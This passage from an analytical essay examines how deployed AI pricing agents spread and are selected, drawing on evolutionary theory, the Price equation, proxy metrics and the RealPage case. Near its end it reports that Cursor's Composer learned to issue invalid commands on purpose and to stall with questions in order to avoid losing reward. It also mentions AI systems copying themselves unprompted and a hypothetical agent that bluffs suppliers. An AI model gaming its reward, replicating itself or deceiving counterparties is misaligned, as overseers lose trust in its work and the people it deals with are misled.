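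The shop also spread for reasons other than profit. Anthropic had Claudius open in New York and London because staff there wanted it, and admitted that the business could not yet reliably make money on even its most popular items. Andon Labs then gave an agent called Luna a whole shop in San Francisco. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the founders did not expect the shop to make much money, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). They told Observer that they wanted to measure what such agents can do (*Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). By September 2026 the shop was "losing money fast", according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). These shopkeeping agents have so far had high fitness without high profits, because their operators keep starting new ones.

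### Copying between lineages

Traits can also pass between agents with no common origin. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so that the second comes to behave like the first although its weights have a separate history. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues similarly copied a way of learning, at least roughly, from LLM pricing agents into a short algorithm that contains no LLM. To imitate how the agents revised prices, the algorithm keeps most of its previous plan, gives more weight to prices that have recently been profitable, and tries only a few higher ones.

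A rival usually sees only a seller's prices, but these may be enough to work out how the seller learns. When both sellers in the two-seller market start at 50, the best reply is 37.5. If one drops to 43.75 and the other knows how customers respond to prices, the other can infer from that one change that its rival moves halfway to the best reply each time. A seller can also copy a rival's prices without copying how it learns. Calzolari and Hanspach suggest that small sellers might use simple rules to follow the price changes of a rival with more sophisticated software.

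Prompts are easier to pass on, because an employee can paste one into a message or post it on a forum. But the recipient may run it on a different model, which can change the result. When Hillenbrand and colleagues had different LLMs choose strategies on the same dashboard, reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) often chose tit-for-tat and reached higher prices than human sellers had. Non-reasoning models more often chose to undercut, and their prices were low.

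Employees who move to another firm copy an agent's traits less exactly. They may remember which settings mattered and rebuild the rest. Hodgson and Knudsen describe habits passing between people in a similar way.

A deployed agent therefore need not have a single parent. Its model might come from one company, its prompt from a rival's former employee, and its price floor from an old spreadsheet. Similarly, bacteria can pick up genes from unrelated neighbours as well as from the parent cell, so different genes in the same bacterium can have different family trees. Lewontin's conditions still work for such agents, but we need to apply them to one layer at a time. If a vendor sells a good learning rate only as part of an expensive subscription, the learning rate will spread only as far as the subscription does, but if sellers can copy the setting by itself, it can spread further.

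Agents can also be alike without copying. A commentary in The Sling argues that pricing on Amazon could become standardised even if sellers use different repricing providers, because of how repricers interact with the Buy Box, the prominent slot that sellers of the same product compete for. In the same way, sharks and dolphins have similar body shapes because both have to move quickly through water. Two agents that respond to price cuts at the same speed may have a common source, or may just have adapted to the same marketplace.

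## Does deliberate engineering break the comparison with natural selection?

In *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952), the economist Edith Penrose objected to such analogies, partly against Alchian, on the grounds that firms change on purpose. She argued that calling an innovation a chance mutation leaves it unexplained, whereas it makes sense as somebody's attempt to do something. She also argued that the analogy relies on motives it leaves out. Animals compete because they have more young than their environment can feed. Firms don't breed, so to explain why there are enough of them for selection to work on, an economist has to assume that people start firms to make money. Firms can also change their surroundings instead of adapting to them. For example, a retailer losing sales to cheaper rivals can advertise or buy one of them.

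Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on the analogy with natural selection, which he had used only to explain it. Profitable firms survive whatever their motives, just as a driver with a map and a driver who guessed can both find petrol on the right road out of Chicago. This reply works well for predicting which road will have traffic, but less well for explaining why. If most drivers had maps, drivers running out of petrol on other roads would explain little of the traffic. Similarly, quick pricing agents could become common because firms copied successful rivals, or because engineers everywhere worked out that quick agents earn more.

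### Blind variation

Biologists call mutation blind. In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1960) defined trials as blind if those that would succeed are no more likely to occur than those that would fail. Blind trials need not be random. A radar beam sweeps the horizon in a fixed order, but its search is blind because the order doesn't depend on where the ships are. A seller that tests every price from 20 to 50 in turn is also searching blindly.

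In the two-seller market, suppose the rival charges 33.3 and a seller charges 40, which earns the seller 2,133. Moving to 35 would raise earnings to 2,217, and moving to 45 would cut them to 1,950. A seller that picks between these moves at random would earn 2,083 on average, less than before. Random changes therefore raise average earnings only if the seller keeps the good ones and reverses the bad ones. An engineer who picks the better direction four times out of five would earn the seller 2,163 on average, a gain even if nobody checks the result.

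Most changes to deployed agents are somewhere in between. For instance, the operators of Anthropic's office shop seem to have guessed right about compulsory price checks and wrong about the chief executive agent.

Campbell argued that the shortcuts people use to avoid blind trials come from earlier blind trials. An engineer may know good learning rates only because colleagues once tried dozens and remembered which ones worked.

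### The dispute over AI systems

Whether foresight matters is also the main issue in a dispute about AI. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would make AI systems selfish. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reconstruct his argument and reject it. In simplified form, it goes:

1. AI systems developed under competition differ from one another, firms keep and copy some more than others, and the copies resemble their sources. Lewontin's conditions therefore hold.
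2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in particular circumstances, such as among relatives or where others return favours, and these are unlikely to apply to advanced AI systems.
3. Competition will therefore tend to produce AI systems that deceive people, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

Boudry and Friederich call an AI system selfish if its own continued existence is among its unconditional goals. Undercutting a competitor does not make an agent selfish in this sense. But economists who predict that markets will produce spiteful or stubborn agents reason in a similar way, inferring which traits selection will favour from the fact that selection happens.

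Boudry and Friederich object mainly to the second step. Selection has made many wild animals selfish, but people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions from the first step as well as wolves do, but breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing. The claim that selection favours selfishness therefore holds for blind selection but need not hold for breeding. Breeding can still be dangerous, since people have bred some dogs to fight.

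Boudry and Friederich also use Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, copying is accurate but imperfect, offspring differ slightly from their parents, and success depends on an individual's own characteristics. Software copies are often perfect, which preserves traits but creates no new variation. Changing a base model replaces much of an agent at once, and a vendor can add the same feature to unrelated agents. A poor pricing agent can also stay in use because its retailer has a cheap warehouse. On this view, deployed agents are a rather marginal case of natural selection even when they meet all three conditions.

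Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process. People can direct which variants appear and which survive, and Boudry and Friederich give more weight to control over survival. Some plant breeders, for example, irradiate seeds to cause random mutations and then choose the plants they like. The variation is blind, but the breeders still decide what kind of crop they get.

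Boudry and Friederich argue that competition can favor safety even when no single breeder makes this decision. It has helped to make flying safer, they say, because passengers care about safety and accidents damage an airline's reputation. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But passengers choose their airline, while retailers, not shoppers, choose the agents that set prices. Competition therefore gives much weaker protection against traits that harm only shoppers or rival sellers.

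In *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn about AI from a biological perspective. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. The breeder scenario is much the same as domestication, but they find it less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich do.

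*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that farmers bred animals for traits that did not make them harder to control, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' blog, adds that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that decades of selection for stronger play have not made chess computers harder to control. That is true, but a chess computer can only choose moves, and an agent that spends money and writes to suppliers needs more supervision.

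Their second reason, which is closer to the markets where deployed agents work, is that AI systems are easy to copy and alter, many people choose among the copies, and a platform or competitor may favour a trait that the developer tried to remove. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, even though many people are doing it. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a central plan, often unintentionally, and dogs became more varied because people wanted different things from them.

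This reply works only if the breeders have different aims. Hunters and shepherds want different dogs, but most retailers want a pricing agent to make money. If they look at similar sales figures, they will make similar choices, and together they could push agents in a direction that none of them had considered. The domestication of animals and plants has likewise worked through unintended effects as well as deliberate selection, according to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated species that return to the wild.

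In July 2026, Boudry wrote in *PNAS* that Müller and his colleagues had overstated how close AI was to a dangerous Darwinian regime. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge increasingly complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. They also cited research in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, though they acknowledged that evolution had not produced this ability.

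Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders had judged animals by their outward traits for millennia without knowing anything about genetics. He agreed that this carries some risk. For example, a retailer that tests a pricing agent during a normal month learns little about how it will behave in a shortage, and the agent may have spread to hundreds of shops before the first shortage comes.

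Boudry also argues that LLMs don't deceive in the biological sense, because a deployed LLM's future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. A moth's misleading wing pattern, by contrast, spreads because it helps the moths that have it leave more offspring. The argument may be right for general-purpose models, whose developers tend to retrain them when they mislead users. It is less convincing for negotiating agents. Suppose an agent bluffs suppliers into lower prices, and the firm copies whichever agent gets the lowest prices. The bluffing prompt then spreads because bluffing worked, even if the agent has no wish to survive and the firm doesn't know that it bluffs.

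Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators look for five properties in an AI system:

- It can replicate itself or start new instances.
- Its prompts, memories, code or similar parts persist in a form that later versions can inherit.
- Something varies those parts, such as fine-tuning or rewriting.
- Rewards, market performance or other pressures select among the variants.
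- It can act on its surroundings, for example through a browser or a company's systems.

A commercial pricing agent could easily have the last four. But it doesn't normally install itself in other shops, so it stays in the breeder scenario no matter how strong the competition is.

Deliberate design could make AI evolution much faster than biological evolution, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, because AI systems could pass on what they had learned and improve without waiting for lucky mutations. Boudry and Friederich think that deliberate design makes the process less Darwinian, and they expect that AI systems able to redesign themselves would plan their own development. Both views could be true, since design can spread a trait quickly and also determine which trait spreads.

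Recent theoretical work treats design and selection as parts of one process. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, replaces random mutation with a directed walk, in which AI systems design their successors while people decide which lineages grow. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, which is selection among existing variants, Lamarckian evolution, and agent-directed evolution, in which agents control where to focus the search for improvements. A pricing agent that passes its learned settings to its replacement would be an example of Lamarckian evolution, because the replacement inherits something acquired during use.

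### Measuring the share of each

The geneticist George Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, gave a formula that separates selection from changes that happen in copying. It bears his name and has nothing to do with the prices of goods. Let zᵢ be the value of some trait in agent i, and let wᵢ be the number of agents in the next period that descend from it, including the agent itself if its firm keeps it. Let Δzᵢ be the difference between the average trait of those descendants and zᵢ. Then the change in the average trait is

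Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) / w̄ + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ) / w̄,

where E and the bars mean averages over the original agents. The first term is selection. It is positive if firms keep and copy agents with more of the trait at a higher rate. The second term covers everything that makes descendants differ from their source, including engineers who edit them.

Suppose ten retailers have one agent each. Six of the agents close 40% of the gap to their best price in each round, and four close 60%, so the average is 48%. One retailer replaces its slower agent with a copy of a quicker one. The vendor's engineers then raise every agent's rate by 10 percentage points. The average is now 60%, a rise of 12 points.

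Here w is 0 for the abandoned agent, 2 for the copied one and 1 for the rest, so w̄ is 1. The average of w times z is

(5 × 40 + 3 × 60 + 2 × 60) / 10 = 50.

Subtracting the original average of 48 gives a covariance of 2. Every descendant gained 10 points from the update, so the second term is 10. Selection therefore accounts for a sixth of the 12-point change, and the engineers' update accounts for the rest.

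If the engineers had instead raised all the agents still at 40% to 60% and left the others alone, the average would also have risen to 60%, again with 2 points from selection and 10 from engineering. But this second update would leave all ten agents at 60%, so firms would have no differences to select between the next year. The first update leaves five agents at 50% and five at 70%, so selection can continue.

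The equation is true by definition, so it can't show what caused either term. Quicker agents may survive more often because they happen to belong to retailers with cheap warehouses, and the first term will still be positive. An experimenter could check by running a second copy of the market in which results have no effect on which agents survive. This is easy in a simulation but rarely possible in a live market.

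The split between engineering and selection also depends on which population one looks at. Suppose the vendor's engineers chose the 10-point increase by trying twenty settings in a simulated market and keeping the best one. Among the retailers this counts as engineering, but inside the vendor it was selection among twenty settings. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Boudry discusses, runs this kind of search automatically. It takes a coding agent from an archive, has an LLM write a new version, and tests that version on benchmarks that people chose.

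Outsiders usually have too little information to calculate either term. They might see that prices now adjust faster but not which agents descend from which. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools and configurations. They propose this for safety reasons, but the records would also supply much of the data needed for the Price equation.

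### Best replies and rankings

Foresight can change which trait spreads, as well as how quickly. In the two-seller market, for example, a fast agent earns less than a slow rival over three rounds when both sellers start at a price of 20.

A fast agent would earn more than a slow one whether its rival is slow (6,158 versus 6,000) or fast (6,509 versus 6,294). Two designers who think ahead will therefore both choose fast agents.

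If each firm instead copies whichever agent earned more, both end up with slow agents. If one of them later tries a fast agent, its profit rises from 6,000 to 6,158, but its rival's rises to 6,294. A firm that judges agents by rank will consider the experiment a failure and go back to the slow agent.

The designer compares the firm's profit with what the same firm would have earned from another choice, while the copier compares the profits of two different firms. The designer therefore doesn't mind if a rival earns more. But fast agents can still spread through copying if firms look beyond their own rival and copy the type with the higher average profit, as in the earlier example with a second market. When half of all agents are fast and agents meet at random, fast agents earn about 6,330 on average and slow ones about 6,150.

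| How firms choose | What both sellers end up using | Profit each |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate the rival and choose the best reply | Fast agents | 6,509 |
| Copy whichever agent earned more in their own market | Slow agents | 6,000 |
| Copy the type with the higher average across many markets | Fast agents | 6,509 |

If firms choose learning algorithms by anticipating their rivals' choices, we can predict a Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing algorithms. Firms that copy successful agents from many markets often reach the same equilibrium without anyone calculating it, provided some firm has tried the right agent. If firms copy a direct rival, the prediction should be about payoff relative to that rival. This can include spite, where an agent accepts a lower payoff to reduce the rival's payoff by more.

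A firm can also use foresight when it designs an agent but not when it decides whether to keep that agent. Its engineers may choose the fast agent because they have worked out that it is the best reply, and its managers may retire it three rounds later because the competitor earned more.

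## Do firms keep the agents that earn the most, or those that look best on a dashboard?

A firm can struggle to tell which of its agents earns the most. Its rivals' profits are private, and its own profit on a sale depends on returns, storage fees and advertising bills that may arrive weeks later. Managers therefore tend to judge agents by numbers that appear on a dashboard straight away, such as revenue or the share of customers won. These numbers are *proxy metrics* because they stand in for profit. If managers keep and copy agents according to a proxy metric, an agent's fitness depends on that metric, and a way of learning that raises the metric can spread even if it lowers profit.

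### What each metric rewards

In the two-seller market, revenue and profit were the same because the sellers had no costs. If each unit instead costs 10, the Nash equilibrium price is 40, and each seller has revenue of 2,400 and profit of 1,800. An agent that adjusts its price to maximize revenue will move to 35 if its rival stays at 40. Its revenue rises to 2,450 and its profit falls to 1,750, so it looks like the better agent on a revenue chart. If both sellers use such agents, prices fall to 33.3, and each seller has less revenue (2,222) and less profit (1,556) than at a price of 40.

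An agent that maximizes revenue ignores unit costs, so it would charge the same price for headphones that cost the shop 10 and headphones that cost it 30. But for downloadable software, which costs almost nothing per copy, revenue is a good guide to profit.

A firm that bids for contracts may judge its agents by their win rate, the share of their bids that succeed. Suppose a job costs the firm 100. An agent that bids 105 and wins nine times in ten earns 4.50 per bid, while one that bids 120 and wins four times in ten earns 8. Choosing agents by win rate favours those that cut their bids sharply after a loss and hardly raise them after a win, and those that avoid contracts other firms want.

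An online seller can easily track how often it holds Amazon's Buy Box. This metric favours agents that learn from rivals' prices and pay little attention to their own margins. Suppose a product costs sellers 20, and 100 customers a day buy from whichever seller holds the Buy Box. An agent that charges 22 and holds it 80% of the time makes a profit of 160 a day, but one that charges 25 and holds it 40% of the time makes 200. The sellers' shares add up to 100%, so if they all switch to undercutting, the average share stays the same while the price falls.

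Ranking negotiating agents by deals closed favours those that concede early. If a product costs 80, an agent that closes nine deals in ten at a price of 90 makes a profit of 90, while one that closes six in ten at 100 makes 120. Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop, would probably have scored well on this metric when it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. Developers who tune a language model on an audience's approval may create a similar gap between the score and the goal.

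### How long it takes to see a difference in profit

Firms could compare profits directly, but profits are noisy. Suppose one agent earns 2% more than another, and a store's weekly profit has a standard deviation of 10%. The number of store-weeks that a firm needs for each agent is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 / 2)² = 392.

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 comes from asking for 80% power, an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real. The last bracket is the noise divided by the difference, and the 2 at the front is there because both agents' averages are noisy.

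A firm with one store on each agent would need seven and a half years to finish the test. A chain with 100 stores could put 50 on each agent and finish in about eight weeks. Halving the difference to 1% would quadruple the requirement to 1,568 store-weeks for each agent. The formula also assumes that each week is independent of the last, but a store's bad weeks often come in a row, so real tests may need longer.

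A firm can choose between agents without a conclusive test. If it runs each agent in one store for 12 weeks and keeps whichever earned more, it will pick the better one about 69% of the time. If it runs them for a year, it will be right about 85% of the time. But if it requires a statistically significant result after 12 weeks, the measured gap must be at least 8%, four times the true one, so the firm will expect far too much of the agent it keeps.

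A proxy metric can be much less noisy than earnings. Suppose each store has 1,000 potential customers a week who decide independently, and one agent wins 50% of them and the other 52%. With a standard deviation of 50 percentage points per customer, the same formula gives a required sample of 9,800 customers per agent, or about ten store-weeks. If the agent with the higher win rate earns 2% less, the firm could copy it into all its stores long before it could detect the loss in its accounts.

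### Advertising that seems to pay

This kind of measurement has been especially hard in advertising. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial companies randomly chose who would see their online ads. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total.

In a typical retail campaign, the retailer spent 14 cents per person on ads. People spent an average of $7 each at the retailer during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75. If the retailer keeps half of each extra dollar as profit, the ads had to raise spending by 35 cents per person to make a 25% return. An experiment with 200,000 people would fail to detect any effect of such a campaign 74% of the time.

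Half of the advertising experiments had a confidence interval for the return on investment at least 100 percentage points wide. Only three of the 25 could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even. Lewis and Rao caution that these results may not apply to small firms or new products, where ads could make a more visible difference.

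They conclude that there is little "selective pressure" on how much firms spend on advertising, and report that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts. Differences between firms that the data don't capture could also explain this, but the experiments make it hard to see how competition could have quickly corrected a firm's mistake.

Advertising dashboards can avoid most of this noise by measuring something else, commonly the *return on advertising spend*, which divides sales to people who saw or clicked an ad by the cost of the ad. Lewis, Rao and Reiley, in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, name clicks as the leading example of the new metrics now widespread in online advertising. But advertisers show ads to people who are already likely to buy. In an example from Lewis and Rao, an ad costs half a cent per view and each extra sale earns $30, so the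 ad pays for itself if it wins one extra customer for every 6,000 views. If the people who see it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than everyone else, that difference is 600 times as large as the effect the advertiser wants to measure.

In 2008, the president of comScore, which supplies data to advertisers, called this kind of comparison "straightforward" in the *Harvard Business Review* and reported a 300% improvement in outcomes. Lewis and Rao point out that if that figure were right, advertising should have cost at least ten times as much as it did.

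eBay tested its own search advertising by switching some of it off. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, found no measurable short-term benefit from ads on searches that included a brand name such as eBay's. The 2015 *Supplement to “Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness”* reports that clicks from the search engine MSN to eBay fell by only 5.6% after eBay stopped buying these ads there, before any correction for the time of year. Ads on other searches did attract new and occasional users. But most of the money went on frequent users, whose purchases the ads did not affect, and the average return was negative.

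Suppose two bidding agents each spend $1,000 on ads for a shop with a 50% profit margin. One bids on searches for the shop's name. The people who click its ads buy $10,000 of goods, but they would have bought $9,900 of them without the ads. The other bids on searches by people who have never heard of the shop, and they buy $3,000 of goods, $2,800 of which they would not have bought without the ads.

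| Agent bids on | Reported sales per $1 spent | Extra sales per $1 spent | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the shop's name | $10 | $0.10 | −$950 |
| Searches by new customers | $3 | $2.80 | +$400 |

A manager who trusts the reported figure will keep the agent that loses money. An agent that learns from the same figure will move towards customers who were about to buy anyway, even if it began by looking for new ones. The metric can therefore shift effort towards those customers through both the agent's learning and the firm's choice of agent.

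### What a short test leaves out

In an *A/B test*, a firm randomly assigns customers, products or stores to two versions and compares the results. Random assignment deals with the targeting problem. But a price change also affects rivals, and a short test may end before they respond.

Suppose both sellers in the original market without costs charge 50 and earn 2,500 a week. One of them tries an agent that cuts its price to 37.5, and the seller earns 2,812 in the first week, 12.5% more than before. If the test ends there, the seller will adopt the agent. In the second week, the rival cuts its price to 34.4, its best reply, and the first seller earns about 2,227 a week from then on. After ten weeks, the first seller has earned about 9% less than it would have if both prices had stayed at 50.

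How long a test needs to be depends on how quickly rivals respond to price changes. If they use repricers that respond within an hour, a week is long enough to show their response, although it may be too short to show a 2% difference in profit. If they review prices once a month, a week-long test will favour undercutting because it can end before they respond.

A firm can also mislead itself by testing two agents on products that compete with each other. If the two sellers in the example were two brands of headphones in the same shop, the brand with the new, undercutting agent would earn 2,812 and the other 1,875. The new agent would look 50% better, but the shop's total profit would have fallen from 5,000 to 4,688, and it would stay at 4,688 if the new agent ran both brands. The firm can avoid this particular mistake by randomising whole stores instead of products.

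### RealPage and the market benchmark

A firm can remove some of the noise by comparing itself with its rivals, since a recession or a heatwave affects them too. According to *Organizational design* (2010), firms often base managers' pay on comparisons with competitors, including market share.

The American antitrust case against RealPage gives unusually detailed evidence of how a vendor and its customers judge pricing software. RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords, using private data that competing landlords share with it. This account comes from the amended complaint of January 2025, published in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), so it consists of allegations. RealPage called the allegations "baseless" when the suit began, according to Multifamily Executive's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Alleged Algorithmic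 Pricing Scheme*.

Landlords who bought RealPage's advisory service agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy, and to change their leasing staff's commission to match. Revenue is probably the better measure for the landlord. Letting 95 flats at $1,500 a month brings in $142,500, while letting 90 at $1,600 brings in $144,000, with five fewer occupied flats to maintain.

Occupancy and revenue favour different learning dispositions. An agent that aims for full buildings cuts the rent when flats stand empty, whereas one that aims for revenue may keep the rent high. RealPage's software had a "revenue protection" mode, which came on when predicted demand was too low to meet a landlord's occupancy target. The mode lowered the target instead of cutting the rent to reach it, and landlords could not turn it off. In June 2023, a landlord with many unlet flats in a busy season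 complained that "something in your model is broken". RealPage replied that the model still predicted more revenue from letting fewer flats at higher rents.

RealPage also advertised that its software would help landlords beat their market by 2–7% a year. Users' lead over the market average shrinks as the software spreads, even if it works as well as before. Suppose users of a pricing agent earn 5% more than everyone else. If a tenth of the market uses it, they beat the market average by about 4.5%. If nine-tenths use it, they beat the average by about 0.5%.

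A comparison with the market also penalises an agent for benefiting rivals. One landlord told RealPage that it had raised rents by more than 25% within eleven months of adopting the software and had brought its competitors' rents up too. Revenue growth counts the landlord's full gain, but a comparison with the market subtracts what its competitors gained. If landlords had kept or dropped software strictly on that comparison, they would have had less reason to keep an agent that raised rents across a neighbourhood. By the logic behind spite, they might even have preferred one that hurt their rivals.

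The vendor can also influence the benchmark. A client asked RealPage why it was comparing the client's building with properties more than 100 miles away when suitable ones were within five miles. RealPage replied that without the distant properties, the building would be at the top of its market, which would make it harder for the software to recommend rent increases.

RealPage also tracked how often landlords accepted its recommendations. It counted a recommendation as accepted if the landlord's price was within 1% of it, and the average acceptance rate for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023 was 40–50%. More than 85% of prices were within 5% of the recommendation. But managers could accept many recommendations at once, while they had to justify each rejection in writing. The acceptance rate therefore partly measures how tedious it was to refuse. Amazon's acceptance figure for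 its Seller Assistant similarly shows that sellers use the advice, but not whether it is profitable.

### When rewarding sales raises profit

A metric that differs from profit is not always a mistake. In 1985 the economist John Vickers showed that an owner who wants profit can do better by hiring a manager who cares about something else, because rivals will react to that manager. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what incentives owners would choose. In their model, each owner has the manager maximise

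α × profit + (1 − α) × revenue,

and the managers then compete, knowing each other's incentives. If α is 1, the manager simply maximises profit. If each unit costs c and sells at price p, the formula reduces to (p − αc) times the quantity sold, so choosing an α below 1 is like telling the manager that units cost less than they do.

Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, the price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 20 units and earns 400. Now suppose one owner rewards its manager partly on sales revenue, with a weight α of 0.625 on profit and the rest on revenue. That manager produces 30 units, and the rival's manager cuts back to 15, because producing more would push the price down further. The first firm now earns 450 and its rival 225. But the other owner can do the same, and in equilibrium both set α at 0.7,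 produce 24 units and earn 288. Customers gain because the price falls from 60 to 52.

The result reverses when firms compete on price. In the two-seller market with unit costs of 10, each owner wants the rival to charge more, and a manager who is slow to cut prices encourages the rival to do so. Owners therefore set α above 1, which penalises sales. In equilibrium α is 1.41, so managers behave as if each unit costs about 14. The price rises from 40 to 42.7, and each firm earns 1,874 instead of 1,800.

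| How the firms compete | Both managers maximise profit | One owner changes α (its profit; rival's profit) | Both owners change α |
|---|---|---|---|
| On quantity (α below 1) | 400 each | 450; 225 | 288 each |
| On price (α above 1) | 1,800 each | 1,808; 1,865 | 1,874 each |

Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, reached the same conclusion about the direction of each effect. For deployed agents, this means a revenue dashboard could help a firm that decides how much to produce or how much capacity to offer, but it shifts incentives in the wrong direction for agents that set prices, as most of those discussed so far do.

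The table also shows why firms might not find the better incentive by comparing results. When one owner penalises sales in the price market, its profit rises by 8 and its rival's by 65, so an owner who judges by rank will reject the change, as with the fast agent earlier. A short test also gives the wrong answer, because the higher price earns 1,791, less than before, until the rival responds. Even after the response, the gain is under half a percent, and at the earlier noise level a firm would need nearly 8,000 store-weeks per agent to detect it.

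Fershtman and Judd note that an owner gains nothing from distorting a manager's incentives if the rival's manager does not react. They found that owners go back to rewarding profit as the number of firms grows, so the argument applies mainly to markets with few sellers. It also requires rivals to know what the manager is aiming for, which Fershtman and Judd think they could learn through repeated play, since firms seldom change their managers' contracts.

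Some evidence suggests that disclosure matters. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Bloomfield found that firms adjusted their production when rivals disclosed paying their chief executives partly for revenue, but found no similar evidence for undisclosed contracts. The evidence is descriptive, so other differences between the firms could explain it.

A deployed agent's goal is usually closer to an undisclosed contract. Anyone can read on BQool's website that its repricer offers a range of goals, but not which one a particular seller has chosen. Rivals would have to infer it from the seller's prices, and they have little time to do so if the firm replaces its agent every few weeks.

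## Do deployed agents learn on the job, and how fast is selection by comparison?

A market can select for ways of learning only if agents learn between replacements. How much they learn depends on which parts of an agent can change, and how often. For example, a repricing agent that a firm replaces every few weeks has only those weeks to learn from its market, and what it learns may not be passed on to its successor.

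| Level | What changes | Rough time for one change |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The agent's reaction to the messages and prices in front of it | Seconds to hours |
| Stored memory | Notes and records that the agent reads again later | Hours to days |
| Online update | The agent's estimate of the best price or bid | Minutes to days |
| Retraining | The weights of the underlying model | Hours to months |
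| Replacement | The model or the vendor | Months to years |
| Firm exit | Everything the firm was running | Years |

An LLM agent can adjust within a conversation although its weights stay fixed. The LLM sellers described earlier could react to results only in this way, by reading the raw price history and naming a price every period. The adjustment lasts only while the history stays in the text that the model reads, unless a tool saves it. For example, before its operators gave it a customer database, Claudius went back on its plan to drop discount codes. Vendors seldom say whether their pricing or negotiating agents save what they learn, so it is hard to tell how common stored memory is.

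There is better evidence for online updates. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, say that sellers and advertisers widely use online learning algorithms to set prices and to bid for display ads. One of the simplest, gradient ascent, revises the price after each result like this:

new price = old price + η × (the rate at which profit rises with price).

The learning rate η sets how far the agent moves. In the two-seller market, the rate at which seller 1's profit rises with its price is 100 − 4p₁ + p₂. The fast agent from earlier has η = ¼, which takes it straight to its best reply, and the slow agent has η = ⅛. Larger values can make prices unstable. If both sellers start at 40 with η = ¾, their prices go to 25, then 43.75, then 20.3, and the swings keep growing.

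How many sellers run software like this is uncertain, since fixed-rule tools still seem to be much more common in online retail.

### Products that retrain on live feedback

The clearest published case of a model whose weights change in response to its users comes from a coding tool. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains the model on the suggestions that users accept and reject. In a simplified version, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

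0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next one. Most other LLM providers, according to Jain, release a new model only every few months. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher.

By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can ship a new version as often as every five hours. They release a version only if it hasn't become significantly worse on a set of tests.

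They also describe two habits they did not intend to teach. At first the training process threw away examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. No customer had chosen an agent with either habit over one without it. In the Price equation, changes like these belong to the second term, while the release tests contribute to the first.

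A pricing vendor could copy the method, but would have less data. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours, whereas a shop may see 1,000 customers in a week. Rivals also react to a shop's prices to win its customers, and may retrain their agents overnight, whereas programmers who reject Tab's suggestions aren't competing with it.

Many LLM agents are at the opposite extreme. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, the name that a customer's software uses to request a model. An updated version gets a new ID. Some older names were aliases. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, as it stood in 2025, an alias pointed to the newest snapshot of a model and typically moved within a week of a release. Two shops with identical prompts could therefore end up with different agents, because a shop that used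 the alias would get the new snapshot without changing anything itself, while one that had requested a dated version would keep its agent.

### Calvano's experiment

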